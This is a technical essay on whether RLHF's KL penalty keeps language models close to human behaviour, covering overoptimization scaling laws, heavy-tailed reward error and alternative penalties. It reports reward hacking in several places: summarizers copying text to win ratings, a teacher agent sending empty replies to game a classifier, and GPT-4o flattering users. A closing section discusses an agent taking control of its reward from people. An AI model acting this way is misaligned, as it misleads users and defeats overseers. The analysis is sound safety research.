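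A coding accident showed that the KL penalty can keep a model's text natural without keeping its content acceptable. A change to the code reversed the sign of the reward, which would usually produce incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. As a result, training pushed the model toward the lowest ratings while keeping its output close to natural language. The researchers had told raters to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write only that, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

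The bug is awkward for the mild-optimization view's claim about safety. The penalty worked, and the output was fluent but, in the words of Ziegler and colleagues, "maximally bad". GPT-2 had learned from a wide range of human writing, so a policy could stay close to it and still write almost exclusively what raters most disliked. Staying close to human text kept the output readable, but whether people would like it depended on the sign of the reward.

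### Copying as a test of prior against reward

In the summarization tasks, the starting model's habits competed with the raters' preferences. For each dataset, the researchers trained one policy directly from GPT-2 and another from an SFT model trained to imitate human-written summaries. Both kinds of policy used 60,000 human comparisons. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) gives the share of summary sentences that do not appear in the source text, and the copying rates below are derived from it. The researchers also checked 30 summaries per model and dataset for accuracy.

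| Source of summaries | Sentences copied, TL;DR | Sentences copied, CNN/Daily Mail | Accurate summaries, TL;DR | Accurate summaries, CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 1% | 3% | not given | not given |
| GPT-2 | 4% | 8% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| GPT-2, then reward training | 71% | 98% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| SFT model | 3% | 16% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| SFT model, then reward training | 6% | 30% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

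GPT-2 occasionally copied sentences from the source text, and reward training alone made copying its main way of summarizing. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and the researchers told raters to penalize inaccuracy but not copying. Raters preferred the copied summaries to the human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles. The researchers disagreed, finding the human summaries accurate and better at conveying the overall message. They suspected that raters who wanted to work fast had learned to look for copied sentences and choose those summaries.

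Copying increased much less when training began from the SFT model. Reward training multiplied the odds that a sentence was copied by only about 2 for both Reddit posts and news articles when it started from the SFT model, compared with about 64 for Reddit posts and 430 for news articles when it started from GPT-2. The starting rates do not explain this difference, because before reward training the two models copied about equally often from Reddit posts, and the SFT model copied twice as often as GPT-2 from news articles.

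Raters would have preferred more copying, since they chose the heavy copier over the policy that began with SFT 80% of the time on Reddit posts and 74% on news. An approval maximizer would have learned to copy heavily regardless of its starting point, so the policy that began with SFT did not maximize approval. The heavy copier didn't either, because raters slightly preferred to it a trivial method that always copied the first three sentences (55% to 45% on Reddit posts, 60% to 40% on news).

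It is harder to say what limited the second policy's copying. The KL penalty was weak, with β at 0.03 for Reddit posts and 0.1 for news, and the researchers had scaled the reward so that its standard deviation under the reference model was 1. A reward one standard deviation higher therefore multiplies a summary's relative probability under the optimal policy by about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and about 300 trillion at β = 0.03. If the reward model had learned the raters' preference for copying, the optimal policy would probably have copied heavily even after SFT.

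Two other explanations seem plausible. SFT may have made long runs of copied text so improbable that the policy rarely produced any to reinforce. Raters also judged samples from the policy as it trained, so if it seldom copied, the reward model would have had few examples from which to learn that they liked copying. In either case, the starting model affected the result by limiting how much copying occurred during training, and the penalty may have contributed little.

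The copying result suggests that a modest amount of feedback can make a rare behavior dominant, so a model that starts by imitating human text may not keep summarizing as people do. It also suggests that the same kind of feedback can leave that behavior rare if training starts from a different model. Neither the base model nor the raters' preferences would have been enough on its own to predict both outcomes.

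In *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues attributed the earlier trouble to the mismatch between raters and researchers. They trained their raters closely and answered questions in a shared chat room, and the raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. The researchers also started every policy from an SFT model. Raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for an SFT model ten times larger. However, raters tended to prefer longer summaries, and the policies ended up writing to the maximum length allowed. Controlling for length reduced the preference for the 6.7-billion-parameter model from 70% to 65%.

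### InstructGPT's penalty and pretraining data

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) introduced InstructGPT, which applied the method to general requests instead of a single task. The base model was GPT-3, with up to 175 billion parameters. About 40 contractors wrote the example answers and ranked the model's outputs, mostly for prompts from OpenAI's customers. The reference model was the SFT model, and β was 0.02.

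That is a very weak penalty. The reward model's scores were on the Bradley–Terry scale, and the researchers shifted them without rescaling, so the best policy multiplies the SFT model's odds by the raters' odds to the fiftieth power. If raters preferred one answer to another by only 55% to 45%, its probability relative to the other would grow by a factor of about 23,000. InstructGPT's exponent of 50 exactly matches the commenter's guess that developers' settings amounted to counting every example 50 times.

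The actual policy may have stopped far short of this target, since training lasted only 256,000 episodes, or 500 batches. Even with this short training, the penalty affected quality. When the researchers varied β, people rated the results best at around 0.01 to 0.02, and poorly both at β = 2 and with no penalty at all (β = 0). The formal target at the best-rated setting is still close to maximization.

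InstructGPT had another tie to human text. During reward training, the researchers mixed in passages from GPT-3's original training data and rewarded the policy for predicting them. They added this term, with a coefficient of 27.8, because RLHF had made the model worse at some standard tests of language ability, which they called an "alignment tax". The scores below are for the 175-billion-parameter models, with a few worked examples in the prompt before each question.

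| Test | GPT-3 | SFT model | RLHF without pretraining data | RLHF with pretraining data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

Strengthening the KL penalty did not work as well as mixing in pretraining data. Using the 1.3-billion-parameter model, with GPT-3 as the reference, Ouyang and colleagues raised β to 2, 100 times its usual value. The reward fell sharply, and performance on SQuAD and DROP still did not fully recover. A likely reason is that the penalty compares the two models only on the policy's own answers to the training prompts, which were customers' requests, so it captures little of how the policy behaves on other kinds of text. The pretraining data covers a much wider range.

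A KL penalty alone, then, did not keep InstructGPT close to GPT-3 in general. Continued training on pretraining data did this better, so RLHF without it would be a weaker case of anchoring to human imitation. Staying close to this data has a drawback, because it also contains human errors. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, people judged the RLHF models somewhat more truthful and informative than GPT-3, except for the smallest model trained with the pretraining mix, which did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size. Ouyang and colleagues warn that mixing in pretraining data may make undesirable behavior more likely where the data contains it.

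### What each stage added

Raters liked the RLHF models best, followed by the SFT model, GPT-3 with a prompt that put it in an instruction-following mode, and GPT-3 without that prompt. Adding pretraining data made little difference to their preferences. The figures below are for the largest InstructGPT model with pretraining data.

| Compared with | InstructGPT preferred | Equivalent lead on the Bradley–Terry scale |
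|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% | 1.7 points |
| GPT-3 with a good prompt | 71% | 0.9 points |
| SFT model | 73% | 1.0 point |

If these leads add up as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, a prompt closed about half the gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT without changing the network. Reward training added about one point beyond SFT, more than SFT had added to the unprompted model. By these figures, the SFT model was about level with the prompted GPT-3. Raters ranked the SFT model higher, but the margins of error are wide enough to allow for this. Size mattered less than training, since raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to a GPT-3 more than 100 times larger.

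The stages were not cleanly separate, because both baselines already reflected some selection for approval. Two researchers each spent an hour looking for the best prompt for GPT-3, and the reward model's scores decided which prompt was used. The reward model also helped determine which SFT model was used in the comparison. That model had trained for 16 passes through the example answers, while reward training started from a different SFT model, trained for two passes with some pretraining data mixed in. The one-point lead over SFT is therefore a difference between two finished models rather than between one model before and after reward training.

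OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes the training process as one that "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, on the grounds that it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. This argument is reasonable for abilities but weaker for behavior, since a small amount of training had been enough to turn GPT-2 into a model that copied text.

Preference rates cannot determine how much a model has changed, because a small change and a large one can produce the same rate. Suppose a judge with one fixed ranking compares a single GPT-3 answer with the best of six others from GPT-3. The best of six wins up to 86% of the time, about as often as InstructGPT did, and its KL divergence from GPT-3 is less than one nat. A model that wrote answers GPT-3 would never give could win just as often. Real raters are less consistent than this judge (InstructGPT's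 agreed with one another about 73% of the time), so matching InstructGPT's win rate by picking the best GPT-3 answer would take more than six draws, but the rate still would not determine the size of the change.

InstructGPT sometimes hedged at length over simple questions. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could predict this accurately and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this habit came partly from the reward, because they had told raters to favor answers that admitted uncertainty.

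Other behaviors suggest a source in pretraining. InstructGPT could often follow instructions in French and answer questions about computer code, though both were rare in the fine-tuning data. In one example, a user asked what a list in a short program was for, and InstructGPT explained it, though not quite correctly. GPT-3's published reply was a set of multiple-choice options, but GPT-3 answered the question about half the time. A policy that kept only those attempts would have a KL divergence from GPT-3 of ln 2, or about 0.7 nats, on that prompt.

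## Reward model overoptimization as the policy moves away from the reference model

People liked InstructGPT best at an intermediate value of the KL penalty coefficient β. A policy that barely moves from the reference model gains little, while one that moves too far starts to exploit the reward model's mistakes, so its reward score keeps rising while the true quality of its answers falls. Researchers call this overoptimization. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. How mild RLHF is in practice depends partly on how far a policy can move before quality falls, and on whether developers stop there.

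### A reward model in place of human raters

Tracking true quality through many training runs would take an enormous number of human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of human raters and defined true quality as its score, the "gold" reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the labels. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter SFT model against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n sampling, and recorded both scores.

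One of the test questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When a small proxy picked the best of 10 answers, it chose "A sponge", which had a gold reward of 0.48. Its pick from 100 answers was about a tornado and had a gold reward of −0.34, and its pick from 30,000 was about a pothole and had a gold reward of 0.55. Gold reward varies erratically on single questions, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many of them. The pothole answer's higher score than the sponge's also shows that the gold model is flawed. The experiment measures the gap between the proxy and the gold model, but not any gap between the gold model and what people actually want.

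### The two curves

Gao and colleagues measured distance as d, the square root of the policy's KL divergence from the initial SFT model. Two formulas fit the average gold reward well:

best-of-n: R(d) = d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b·ln d)

Here a and b replace their α and β, because β already stands for the penalty coefficient. Each method has its own values of a and b. The reward is zero for the initial policy and is measured in standard deviations of the gold scores.

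The coefficient a sets how much true quality the policy gains per unit of distance before losses set in. Gao and colleagues connect it to ordinary noise. If the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the gold score, half of any rise in the proxy score reflects a rise in the gold score. Such noise slows progress but cannot reverse it. The coefficient b sets how quickly the gains shrink and turn into losses. Gao and colleagues attribute b mostly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

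The gold reward peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = a/(2b), where the gold reward is a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1), where the gold reward is b·d.

Gao and colleagues plot their coefficients without printing the values, so this example for best-of-n uses invented ones, a = 1 and b = 0.2. Gold reward then peaks at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers. At that point it is 1.25 standard deviations above its starting value. Choosing from 60,000 answers, or about 10 nats, would reduce it to 1.16. The researchers chose the formula using data only up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted their results out to n = 60,000.

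The shape of each curve around its peak doesn't depend on the coefficients:

| KL divergence, relative to the peak | Share of the peak gain, best-of-n | Share of the peak gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 53% | 68% |
| One quarter | 75% | 85% |
| One half | 91% | 95% |
| At the peak | 100% | 100% |
| Double | 83% | 92% |
| Four times | 0% | 61% |

The peaks are broad, so a developer who stopped a reinforcement learning run at half the peak's KL divergence would lose only about 5% of the possible gain. A fairly mild policy therefore need not be much worse. The formula for reinforcement learning is less reliable very close to zero KL divergence, where its slope is infinite.

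### What moves the peak

Larger proxy reward models allowed more optimization. In the reinforcement learning runs, the coefficient a hardly changed with reward model size, while b fell steadily as the model grew. The peak depends exponentially on a/b, so it is very sensitive to b. With invented values of a = 0.6 and b = 0.2, gold reward peaks at 55 nats with a gain of 1.48. Lowering b to 0.18 moves the peak to 106 nats and raises the gain to 1.86.

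More comparisons helped too, though less predictably. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many fresh comparisons improved gold reward substantially, while training four times on the same ones made no difference. Policy size mattered less than one might expect, though Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes. The 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and so gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same.

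Developers can also collect new ratings during training and replace the reward model. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies if a developer does this over k equal rounds, on the assumption that the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up:

R(d) = d · (a − b·ln d + b·ln k)

The peak is then k times as high and k times as far from the start. KL divergence is the square of this distance, so four rounds would move a peak from 55 nats to about 870. They expect the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds, and the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that repeated retraining brings diminishing gains.

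This complicates the mild-optimization view. Quality peaks where the reward model becomes unreliable, which may have little to do with where the policy stops resembling its reference model. A developer with a better reward model, or a steady supply of new ratings, has good reason to train further. If assistants stay close to human imitation only because reward models are poor, we should expect them to move away from it as reward models improve.

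### The penalty as a way of stopping early

Gao and colleagues used no KL penalty in nearly all their reinforcement learning runs. When they varied the penalty in one experiment, a penalized policy had a higher proxy score than an unpenalized policy at the same KL divergence, but no higher gold reward. The penalty made the policy settle closer to the reference model, much as stopping the run early would. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings, and PPO was already limiting how much the policy changed at each step.

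*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) seems to conflict with this. With an ordinary reward model, PPO produced much better policies with a KL penalty than without one. The two findings are compatible if the unpenalized runs continued past their peak performance. Stopping those runs sooner might then have worked as well as adding the penalty.

The finding is compatible with mild optimization, since early stopping also limits optimization. However, it undercuts the idea that the penalty produces better answers at a given KL divergence. In theory, the penalized objective selects the policy with the highest proxy score for its KL divergence, but here the higher proxy score did not improve quality.

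KL divergence is also a poor way to compare methods. Lambert notes in *Lecture 9* that the reinforcement learning runs used about 10 times as much KL divergence as best-of-n. The two methods look much more alike at equal proxy scores, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher gold reward. A policy can change in ways unrelated to reward, which adds to its divergence without making it more optimized. Gao and colleagues point out that the opposite can also happen, since a small, well-aimed change can alter behavior a great deal. Under *scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, the forum version of the paper, they explained that they used KL divergence mostly because earlier work had.

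### Heavy-tailed reward error

If independent normal noise can't make quality fall, some other kind of error must be responsible. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the reward as the sum of an answer's true value and an error, and ask how often very large errors occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential as that value grows. Financial market returns are a familiar example.

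Suppose that among the reference model's answers, the chance of an error above t is 1/t³. Errors above 1,000 points then occur once in a billion answers. A policy that gives such answers 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the reference model, raises its average reward by at least 10 points. Its KL divergence is

0.01 × ln(0.01 / 10⁻⁹) + 0.99 × ln 0.99 ≈ 0.15 nats

It could instead aim for errors above a million points and make them once in 100,000 answers. The gain would again be at least 10 points. The table compares the cost of both strategies under three distributions:

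| Chance of an error above t | KL to exceed 1,000 points in 1% of answers | KL to exceed 1,000,000 points in 0.001% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, 1/t³ (heavy-tailed) | 0.15 nats | 0.0003 nats |
| Exponential, e^−t (light-tailed) | 9.9 nats | 10 nats |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 (light-tailed) | 5,000 nats | 5,000,000 nats |

With the power law, errors add less and less KL divergence as they become rarer and larger. If the policy makes them slightly more often than in this example, average reward can grow without limit while KL divergence shrinks toward zero. With light tails, the extreme answers are so improbable under the reference model that raising their probability adds at least as much KL divergence as before. Kwa and colleagues prove that this difference holds in general.

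In the heavy-tailed case, the policy earns an enormous reward. Its true value hardly changes, because it gives the reference model's usual answers nearly all the time, and it could be worse than the reference model if the overrated answers do harm. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. Strengthening the penalty doesn't help. The formula for the best policy divides by Z, the reference model's average of e^(r/β), and this average is infinite at every β for a heavy-tailed reward, so the objective has no best policy.

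Filtering, which keeps only answers whose reward exceeds a threshold, has a similar weakness. Kwa and colleagues show, under slightly stronger conditions, that the average true value of the remaining answers falls back to the reference model's average as the threshold rises. A quantilizer with a very strict cutoff would therefore gain nothing from a heavy-tailed score, although its limit on expected harm would still hold.

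The result is much better when the error is light-tailed and independent of true value. If true value also has no upper limit, the best policy's true value grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens, because a very high reward usually comes partly from true value and partly from error.

### Tests on real reward models

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and a 7-billion-parameter model called Starling. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 passages written by a Llama chat model. The Pythia-based model's scores on random tokens looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores on the Llama passages. It was unclear whether Starling's scores on random tokens had heavy tails.

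They also used a search algorithm to look for token sequences that Starling would overrate. The best one it found scored only about 1.9 points above the chat model's average and was extraordinarily improbable. A policy that gave it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain about 0.02 points of reward. Simple filtering would gain far more for the same divergence.

This is reassuring about these two reward models, but the search covered only a tiny part of a space of more than 10^2000 sequences. The tests also measured total reward rather than error, and light-tailed rewards suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues think future sources of reward could be heavy-tailed, as trading profit naturally is.

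If reward models have light tails, Gao and colleagues' falling curves still need an explanation. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the error depends on true value, and one of their examples shows how this could work. Suppose true value follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model scores very good and very bad answers exactly, but for answers within one standard deviation of average it adds noise with a standard deviation of 2. The top 37% of answers by score have an average true value of 0.74, but the top 5% average only 0.34. Harder selection makes the answers worse, even though every distribution here is light-tailed, because most of the highest scores belong to ordinary answers that received large positive noise. With exact scores, the top 5% would average about 2.

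Other work also finds that where a reward model's errors fall matters more than their overall size. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) shows that errors on the very best answers have by far the largest effect. A policy trained on a reward with such errors can look fine at small KL divergences, but its win rate then collapses. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that overrating every answer by the same amount does no damage. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, true reward changes direction at most once as selection by best-of-n and similar methods gets stronger. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

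### Alternatives to the KL penalty

The heavy-tail problem arises because KL divergence uses the logarithm of the probability ratio. Making an answer 10 million times likelier adds only 16 to its log ratio. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself over the policy's answers and subtracts 1. The policy that gave billion-to-one answers 1% of the time had a KL divergence of 0.15 nats, but its chi-squared divergence is about 100,000. Aiming for larger and rarer errors raises this to about 100 million instead of lowering it. A policy's average reward can't exceed the reference model's by more than σ · √(chi-squared divergence), where σ is the standard deviation of reward under the reference model. This limit disappears only if the tails are so heavy that σ is infinite.

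*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) tested the Rényi divergence, which at order 2 equals the logarithm of 1 plus the chi-squared divergence. In an experiment where training attacked the reward model through unusual token sequences, the gold reward rose and then collapsed under a KL penalty. It typically rose and leveled off under Rényi penalties of order 2 and higher. The attack made the rewards heavy-tailed, so the light tails that Kwa and colleagues found in ordinary text may not hold when optimization favors exceptions.

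A support-based penalty depends on whether the reward model has seen similar text, not on how far the policy has moved from the reference model. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, trained a model to predict the next token in the reward model's training data. They call an answer unsupported if it contains any token that this predictor rules out. The proxy reward model agreed with a gold model about which of two answers was better 75.91% of the time when the policy's answers were supported, but only 58.10% of the time when they were unsupported, which is not far above chance. Unsupported answers also became more common during training. Their method assigns the lowest possible value to unsupported tokens and doesn't change the values of the others. It prevented overoptimization better than the methods they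 compared it with, including a KL penalty.

Dai and colleagues object that a KL penalty holds the policy near its starting point even where the reward model is accurate. This is a good argument about reward quality. But their method anchors the policy to the reward model's training data, so a policy could move far from its reference model without penalty. The method therefore protects against a bad reward model but doesn't keep the assistant an imitator of humans.

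Another remedy is to limit the reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* notes that a bounded reward rules out the heavy-tail problem, though a bounded reward for a trading system would teach it to ignore very large gains and losses. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) used a transformation that flattens high rewards, so the policy stops moving away from its reference once an answer is good enough. The transformed reward needed a weaker penalty than the raw one to reach the same KL divergence. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) instead steers training toward solutions where small changes to the network barely affect the reward, because reward models tend to be more accurate there. This worked better than a KL penalty in a range of experiments, including ordinary RLHF.

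### Measurements since 2022

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that methods that train directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model, also overoptimize. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fit the rate at which GPT-4 preferred these methods' answers, with half the error of a quadratic curve.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they found the highest gold reward that best-of-n could reach with up to 8,192 answers, a KL divergence of about 8 nats from the reference model. This peak grew as the square root of ln M. The pattern held for larger proxies,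 for realistically noisy labels, and when they reweighted the reference model's answers according to the formula for π*.

Their theory explains why data helps so slowly. The possible gain in true reward is at most about σ · √(2 · min(K, ln(pM))), where K is the KL budget in nats, σ is the standard deviation of true reward, M is the number of comparisons, and p reflects how well comparisons carry over from one prompt to another. Beyond ln(pM) nats, the comparisons set the limit, so a larger KL budget doesn't raise it. Ten times as many comparisons raise this threshold by only 2.3 nats, and the 500-fold increase in the experiment raises it by about 6. On this account, even a large set of ratings supports only modest optimization, which is more favorable to mildness than the sensitive peaks of Gao and colleagues' formula. However, Aouad and colleagues only selected among the reference model's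 answers and didn't train a policy, and trained policies use KL divergence much less efficiently.

The same KL divergence from the reference model can be safe for one model but not for another. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) trained Pythia models of three sizes with an entropy bonus instead of a KL penalty. The KL divergence of the 1-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter models grew steadily without immediate problems, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model was severely overoptimized at similar values. With a KL penalty, the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained stably and stayed close to the reference model.

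Quality can also fall early in training. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model's accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of 476, while its proxy reward rose. The logged KL divergence rose from 0.0009 to 0.007 over the same steps. If these are averages per token, as in many training logs, the divergence over a 300-token answer would be about 2 nats at step 45. Keeping the divergence small gives little protection when the reward favors wrong answers from the start.

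### How many nats training runs use

There are few published figures for how far finished commercial assistants have moved from their reference models, so the best evidence comes from research. Choosing the best of 16 answers moves the policy less than 2 nats of KL divergence from the reference model. Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 6 to 10 nats over passages of 24 tokens. Gao and colleagues' best-of-n experiments reached 10 nats, and their reinforcement learning experiments went about 10 times as far, moving the policies by tens of nats or more.

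Answer length accounts for some of the difference. At Ziegler and colleagues' lower rate of 0.25 nats per token, a 200-token answer would have a divergence of 50 nats. A best-of-n filter would need about 10^22 samples to diverge that much. A quantilizer with the same divergence could make an answer 5 × 10^21 times more likely than it is under the reference model, which is hardly a limit. A typical reinforcement learning run is therefore not mild by the standards of quantilizer theory. Some of the divergence comes from changes unrelated to reward, so the figure overstates how hard the run has optimized for approval.

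It is harder to tell whether a run stops before true reward peaks, because the proxy score keeps rising both before and after the peak. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), from Anthropic, describes a check in which researchers split their human comparisons in half, trained a separate 52-billion-parameter preference model on each half, and trained policies against only one of the two models. As training went on, the model used for training rated the policies increasingly higher than the other model did. This check would miss any mistakes the two models share.

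Developers can also ask people directly, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT. This tends to put a model near the peak of its raters' approval, where the curve is flat, so moving closer to the reference model would lower approval only slightly. But the location of the peak depends on what the developer measures. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o three days after release because it flattered users to an extreme degree. As Lambert recounts, the model had done well on offline benchmarks, and users in trials had preferred it. Expert testers had said it felt off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery that could have stopped the release.

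## A language model that learned to say nothing within a small KL budget

A developer who stops reward training early, or keeps a strong penalty, gets a policy that is close to its reference model. The mild-optimization view's safety claim also assumes that the policy stays close to the people whose writing the reference model imitates. Cohen and colleagues prove that a policy can stay close to the reference model without staying close to those people. They also trained a language model that learned to say almost nothing while its KL divergence from the reference model stayed within 20 nats.

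### Imitating a person and staying close to one

Pretraining minimizes the KL divergence from people to the model, an average over the text people write. The model's loss rises a lot if it gives a tiny probability to something a person wrote, but very little if it gives a small probability to something nobody would write. The RLHF penalty averages over the policy's answers and compares the policy with the pretrained model. A developer who cares about safety would like to limit the divergence of the policy from people, but neither stage measures it.

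This would hardly matter with ordinary distances. If two towns are each a mile from a third, they are at most two miles apart, by the triangle inequality. Cohen and colleagues show that KL divergence violates this rule, using an example with only two possible actions. Suppose a trusted person never takes one of them, and an imitator takes it 0.5% of the time. The divergence from the person to the imitator is −ln 0.995, or 0.005 nats, so the imitation is excellent. A policy identical to the imitator has zero divergence from it, but its divergence from the person is infinite because it sometimes takes the action that the person never takes.

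The KL divergence from the person is infinite only if the person never takes the action, but the problem remains if they take it rarely. If the person takes it once in a million times, a policy that takes it every time is 13.8 nats from the person, yet it could still be within a budget of 5.3 nats from the imitative model.

### What an ideal imitator cannot rule out

This proof doesn't show that a good imitator would leave room for dangerous actions in particular. To show that, Cohen and colleagues turn to Solomonoff induction, an idealized form of Bayesian prediction that treats every computer program as a possible explanation of the data. A program n bits long starts with a weight of 2^−n, so shorter programs count as more plausible, and programs lose weight when they predict badly. Given a long record of a person's actions, this predictor learns to imitate that person.

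Their main theorem concerns events that have never happened before. One example of an event is that the agent's next action will probably send an email to the White House. Choose any goal, and any score below the best achievable one. When the new event occurs, there is a policy that beats this score from then on, and its KL divergence from the imitator, in bits, is less than

K(event) + K(goal) + K(target) + d

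Here K is the length of the shortest program that describes something, and d is a small constant. The target is the score to beat multiplied by the probability the imitator gave to everything so far. One bit is about 0.69 nats. The bound doesn't depend on how safely the person behaved, and it barely grows with how long the policy acts.

The proof starts with any program that predicts the person. A variant of that program makes the same predictions until the event happens, then searches for a policy that beats the target and predicts that the person will follow it. The variant is longer by the number of bits in the formula. No amount of data from before the event can favor one program over the other. If the extra length is 30 bits, the variants of all the programs together hold at least about a billionth of the total weight. The imitator therefore gives the whole course of high-scoring behavior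 a probability of at least about a billionth. A policy that follows this course has a divergence of at most 30 bits, or about 21 nats, however long it continues.

The policy can also wait before deviating from the imitator. Copying the imitator adds no KL divergence, so the policy can still use its whole budget when a suitable event occurs.

The theorem is about high scores, and concluding that they lead to harm requires a further assumption. Cohen and colleagues assume that the agent can secure the maximum reward permanently only by taking control of its reward away from people. The agent's goal, the sum of its rewards, has a very short description, which makes the bound tighter. If the highest-scoring behavior were harmless, constraining it only weakly would be harmless too.

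### Why more imitation data barely helps

More examples make the imitator more accurate in familiar situations, but they do little to make a larger KL budget safe. The amount of data doesn't appear in the bound. More data helps only because more of the simple events have already happened, so the simplest event that has never happened takes slightly longer to describe.

Cohen and colleagues prove that this length grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit, including the logarithm of the logarithm. They use the arrival of a particular time step as the event. Step 10^100, for example, has never happened before, and a very short program can describe that number. However long the record becomes, there is always a later step whose number has a short description.

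The proof guarantees that a simple new event will eventually occur, but it may be extremely far in the future. The paper's practical example is more persuasive. Developers of self-driving cars have huge datasets, yet their cars still encounter road conditions that the data doesn't contain.

Limiting total variation distance instead of KL divergence could be worse. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes, so a limit of 1% would let a policy give 1% probability to something the person never does. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximize the score, even when the reference model is a perfect copy of the person. A KL limit at least prevents the policy from doing anything to which the reference model gives zero probability.

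### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues used Mixtral-8x7B, an open base model, as the reference model, as the student in a conversation, and as the starting point for the agent, which wrote the teacher's lines. Each time the student finished a reply, a small classifier scored how positive it was from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Conversations ended after 256 tokens.

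They first tried the usual fixed penalty per token but could not tune it. Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this also prevented the agent from learning anything. They therefore built a policy that could not exceed a set KL budget for the whole conversation. At each token, the network's output set the share of the remaining budget to use. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because it got much less reward than the others.

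The agents mostly learned to send empty replies rather than encourage the student, and this led the student to reply with nothing as well. The classifier rated an empty reply as neutral, worth 0.5, so ten empty replies earned 5 and took up little space, while one delighted reply could earn at most 1. The 20-nat agents also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more exchanges into the 256 tokens. The 10-nat agents' KL budget was too small for them to make that switch or to make empty replies certain, but they used nearly all of it to make empty replies more likely.

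Most of the agents' KL divergence from the base model came from the first few replies. After a couple of blank turns, the base model also assigns high probability to more blank turns, so continuing the pattern adds almost no divergence. Similarly, the policy in the proof incurs a one-time divergence when it switches to a simple behavior that the reference model then continues.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, acting as a judge, compared pairs of transcripts:

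| Comparison | First teacher judged better | First teacher judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10-nat agents | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Base model against 20-nat agents | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10-nat agents against 20-nat agents | 82.3% | 85.7% |

Gao and colleagues had already shown that quality can fall as a policy moves away from its reference model. This experiment adds a reason why bad, high-scoring policies can exist at a moderate divergence: a base model gives simple patterns more probability than people do.

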